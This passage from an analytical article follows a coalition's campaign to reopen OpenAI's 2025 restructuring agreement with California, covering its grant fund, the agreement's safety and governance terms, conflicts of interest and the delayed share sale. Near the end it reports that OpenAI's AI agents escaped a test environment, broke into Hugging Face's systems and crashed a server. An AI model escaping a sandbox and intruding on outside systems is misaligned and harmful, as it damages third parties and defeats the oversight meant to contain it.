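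Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy, citing its timing, the famous names and OpenAI's need for Bonta's approval. Aguilar was harsher. Before OpenAI named the members, he told Obsolete that "pandering is the right word". Afterwards he called the commission "a calculated PR stunt to distract us from the real issue", which he thought was the transfer of OpenAI's nonprofit assets into private hands. He said it reminded him of 2008, when the banks that had helped crash the economy decided that other people needed to be taught financial literacy.

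Some of his allies took part anyway. Over three months the commissioners heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. In its report, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) quoted the San Francisco Foundation, PICO California and an executive of the Kapor Foundation. All three organizations had signed the petition. The commissioners wrote that they had initiated every meeting and that OpenAI had given them "unfettered access" to its senior researchers.

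They also agreed with the coalition on several points. They recommended a fair valuation of any assets transferred to or governed by the nonprofit, stricter rules on conflicts of interest, and directors whose highest loyalty is to the public mission. They wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware to continue their oversight. But they did not propose a separate foundation. They thought the existing nonprofit could do the job if it had guaranteed funding and protection from interference by the company.

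Most of the report is about how to give money away. The commissioners suggested funding community organizing, AI literacy, local arts, independent safety testing and a trial "AI dividend" in a region where automation had displaced workers. They also wanted fixed terms for grantmaking staff, as well as public reports on how community feedback had changed decisions. Many of these recommendations were vague, and none bound OpenAI. Zingale's main argument, which he made to Newsday, was that AI is too important to entrust to any one sector, whether business or government, and that a nonprofit gives the public a way to take part.

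The public record doesn't establish whether OpenAI meant the commission as a distraction. Aguilar was right that it had no power over the issues he cared about. On May 5, more than two months before the commissioners reported, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it never asked them to value the nonprofit's assets. But the commissioners were not simply loyal to OpenAI. Ross later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there was an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company, and he called its subpoenas to nonprofits "distressing".

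### The People-First AI Fund

The commissioners' most concrete proposal was an emergency fund for struggling community organizations. They did not suggest an amount, and they warned that the fund would not replace the larger changes they wanted. OpenAI promised $50 million that month and opened applications in September, according to OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025).

Applicants needed annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. OpenAI asked for projects that would support AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, but winners could spend the money however they liked. More than 3,000 nonprofits applied. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and OpenAI's board made the final choice, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. In December the nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each. Few specialized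 in technology. The recipients included news organizations and dance companies, whose work is hard to connect with AGI under either version of the charity's purpose.

The foundation later gave out the remaining $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Applications for the new round closed on July 15, 2026. Kindora (2026), a grant-finding service, listed three categories: community services such as legal aid and help with public benefits, arts and culture including libraries, and local journalism. The budget limits stayed the same, and a grant could not exceed a tenth of the recipient's annual budget, so awards were capped at $1 million for the largest eligible groups and $50,000 for the smallest.

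This was a big increase from 2024, when the nonprofit made $7.5 million in grants. But $50 million is about 0.04 percent of a $130 billion stake. Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, which in this case would be $6.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. Its wealth is also mostly stock, so it could not spend on that scale without selling shares.

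Besides the fund, the foundation has pledged $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, although the Associated Press (2025) noted that it had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argues that keeping the stock is good for charity because the nonprofit will have more to give as the company grows. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation has a similar arrangement, controlling drug companies and funding research. Critics of the comparison point out that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent and that its grants are large and predictable.

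Coalition members disagreed about what was wrong with the fund. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", which implies that larger ones would help. Bracy called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion." Her objection fits the coalition's legal case better, because that case was always about who controls the assets. In the same article, Aguilar asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

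One coalition member, PICO California, has received $450,000 from the fund, more than twice the average grant. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the application was fairly light and the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. He said PICO would stay active in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

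## The October 2025 agreement and the campaign to reopen it

Bonta ended his review of the restructuring with an agreement instead of a lawsuit. In a six-page memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI made commitments about how its nonprofit would control the new PBC, and Bonta agreed not to object (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Jennings issued a similar statement for Delaware, and OpenAI announced the next day that the restructuring was complete.

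### How the agreement works

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which is separate from its 26 percent financial stake. As long as the nonprofit holds this stock, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the PBC's directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

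The agreement suspends the PBC's usual balancing rule for "safety and security issues", on which directors may consider only the mission, but it doesn't define those issues. Holding back a dangerous model is clearly a safety decision, but hurrying a release because a competitor is about to launch could be treated as ordinary business, in which case the balancing rule would apply.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across OpenAI. It can halt the release of a model even if the risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the PBC's board meetings but may not be a PBC director. The PBC must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

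The nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He may hire experts to review such a step at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement doesn't give him an explicit veto, so he would probably have to rely on his general powers over charities to stop a change.

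Under paragraph 22, Bonta's promise not to object also depends on the information OpenAI gave him, including an assurance that the restructuring was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The promise holds only if OpenAI left out no facts material to his review. In paragraph 28, Bonta adds that he is relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told him, and that he waives none of his rights.

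These two paragraphs give the coalition its best legal opening. It only has to convince Bonta that OpenAI misled him or withheld something important, not that he made a bad bargain. But the agreement sets no penalty and includes no procedure for undoing the restructuring. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco.

### What the coalition got

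| The coalition's demand | The 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| A separate, independent charity to hold the assets | The existing nonprofit keeps both its financial stake and its control |
| An independent valuation | No valuation, only OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair |
| A forensic accounting of the assets | Nothing |
| A truly independent board for the nonprofit | The safety chair and, within a year, one more director must stay off the PBC's board |
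| Continued scrutiny by the Attorney General | Regular meetings with OpenAI and notice of some major changes |

The coalition commended Bonta for listening to its concerns and for showing a commitment to enforcing directors' duties and addressing conflicts of interest, according to the San Francisco Foundation. But it still objected to the nonprofit's lack of independence and to how OpenAI's assets had been valued. Judith Bell, speaking for the foundation, said of the overlapping boards, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." She was speaking to CalMatters, whose article LAist published as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

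Aguilar told the same reporters that the nonprofit remained "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees". He said this had been the coalition's biggest objection and that nothing in the announcement suggested any meaningful change. He believed OpenAI had lost its way when key executives realized how much money they could make.

He was wrong that nothing had changed, since the December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. But his objection identifies a real problem with the agreement. At the time, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The power to fire the PBC's directors is a weak check when nearly everyone who holds it is one of those directors. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role" but thought a lot would depend on who served on it and how close they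 were to OpenAI.

The attorneys general defended the concessions in the agreement as real. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritized safety and stayed in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Jennings said she had worked to keep the safety mission ahead of profit and to make sure the restructuring treated the nonprofit fairly, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

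Part of the disagreement was about what to compare the agreement with. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the other main group of critics, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. Aguilar's coalition compared the agreement with the independent foundations created through the health insurance conversions, and by that standard the coalition had lost.

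### Evidence from Musk v. Altman

After Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026, the coalition used the evidence in a May 6 letter asking Bonta to reconsider, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, and that OpenAI had not fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott.

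The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation before the public share sale and for the nonprofit to receive whatever it was owed. It also wanted him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the agreement were enough to protect the assets.

Aguilar said there was growing evidence "suggesting OpenAI withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's approval. If so, Bonta could argue that, under the agreement's conditions, his promise not to object no longer bound him. But evidence that executives wanted to get rich, or that Microsoft had influence over the board, doesn't by itself show that OpenAI hid anything from Bonta. His staff had investigated for a year and a half and may have seen the same documents. The coalition would need to compare the trial record with OpenAI's submissions to his office, which are not public.

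Some of the testimony favored OpenAI. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has restrained the company.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less helpful to OpenAI's case when he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which gives a nonprofit committee the final decision on whether a model is safe to release.

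Musk lost later in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's share sale, but because it was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets.

### The Cerebras complaint

The coalition wrote to Bonta again within about a week of the verdict, this time about OpenAI's contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called the contract "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office and to make OpenAI hand over documents.

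*OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the agreement's first year, puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it about two months after the agreement. Its writers refer to the coalition's May letter as their own. The timing could help the coalition because, if OpenAI was already negotiating with Cerebras in October 2025, the directors' stakes might be among the material facts it had to disclose.

The legal argument is less certain. The coalition relied on a section of California's nonprofit law that covers deals in which a charity's directors have a material financial interest. Only Altman and D'Angelo were directors, so the other two holdings matter less. The section may not apply if the buyer was the PBC rather than the charity. A conflict of interest also doesn't prove that OpenAI overpaid, since disinterested directors can approve a fair deal after full disclosure. Russell quoted no response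 from OpenAI or Bonta.

Besides Cerebras, *OpenAI Report Card* mentions Helion, an energy company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI and in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company and OpenAI business partner. These ties make Aguilar's complaint about independence more persuasive, because a director could have no management job at OpenAI and still profit from its business decisions.

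### The appeal to investors

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for a public share sale but had not decided when to hold it, according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). The coalition then took its complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to make OpenAI disclose every governance risk and what each could cost investors.

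Montana's Attorney General, Austin Knudsen, and nine colleagues had already asked the SEC on May 12 to examine OpenAI's filings carefully because of Altman's outside investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They worried that state pension funds might have to buy the shares through index funds and similar investments.

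Aguilar and Bracy made the coalition's case publicly on July 22. They wrote that investors would be buying into a company controlled by a charity that must put its mission ahead of the share price. The charity could sell all its ordinary shares and still keep control, and it would then no longer lose money when the share price fell. They also warned that a court or regulator might later order OpenAI to give the nonprofit more equity.

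Such an order could be expensive for the other shareholders. If the nonprofit's stake rose from 26 to 30 percent, their combined share would fall from 74 to 70 percent, so they would lose about 5 percent of their holdings. If the company were worth $1 trillion, they would lose $40 billion.

The coalition had argued for a year that the nonprofit was too weak to restrain the company, but in the article it warned investors that the nonprofit might be strong enough to cost them money. Both could be true, because the nonprofit has legal powers that its current directors may be unwilling to use. New directors or a judge might decide that those powers should be used.

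Aguilar and Bracy overstated two points. They wrote that the nonprofit has sole authority over safety and security decisions, but under the agreement the PBC's board also makes such decisions, subject to the committee's approval. They also wrote that "no independent appraiser" had confirmed a fair price, without mentioning Moelis, the bank Jennings hired, which the Delaware Department of Justice described as an independent financial adviser.

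Moelis's work may or may not have included a formal appraisal. Jennings did not announce what the bank concluded about the price, and the California agreement contains only OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair. Aguilar and Bracy's claim would have been easier to defend if they had written that the public has never seen an independent valuation.

The SEC could help the coalition only indirectly, by delaying a share sale or demanding fuller disclosure. It doesn't enforce charity law and could not move the nonprofit's assets to another foundation. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to any of the coalition's 2026 letters.

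### OpenAI's compliance after one year

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board alone.

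Christiano's appointment met the requirement. *OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with doing the minimum but not with good intent, and suggests the appointment was a public relations move. The criticism of the timing is speculative, and Christiano's background suits a board whose most important remaining power is over safety. A better argument is that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so they can easily outvote Kolter and Christiano.

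OpenAI has apparently not met its duty to report on its mission. The PBC promised fully public reports on its progress "at least annually". Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had published none, and expected the first soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. No report is known to have appeared by early December. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it still has time, but more than a year has passed since the restructuring closed.

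The most serious compliance question concerns safety. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

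Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The word "potentially" is justified, because the rule limits what directors may consider but doesn't guarantee that they, or the engineers below them, will decide well. To show a breach, critics would need evidence that the board let commercial interests influence its decisions. The public doesn't know whether Kolter's committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

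The committee may also lack the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had no chief executive as of September.

The coalition makes a weaker charge in *OpenAI Report Card*, that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. Fortune (2026) did find that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". But the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain knew of no change to OpenAI's mission since the restructuring.

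### Bonta's investigations and the delayed share sale

Bonta has not publicly agreed to reopen the agreement. In their July article, Aguilar and Bracy reported that his office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in response to a public records request, but they did not report what it was about. WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported that the office had also refused to release its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that protect investigative and certain other files. Neither response shows that Bonta was looking into the charitable assets.

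Attorney General Bonta's known actions since then have concerned safety. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving the public about safety and calling it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

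The lawsuit could still help the coalition. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards, the company will have a harder time arguing that its directors put the mission first. Documents from the case might also show what the nonprofit's safety committee knew.

OpenAI has pushed back its IPO. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that Brockman said in early November the company expected to be ready that year. By December 1, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

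The delay gives the coalition more time to persuade Bonta. A public share sale requires 21 days' notice to him only if it involves a change of control or weakens the Class N shares. After the sale, giving the nonprofit more equity would be politically harder, because pension funds and ordinary savers would bear some of the cost.
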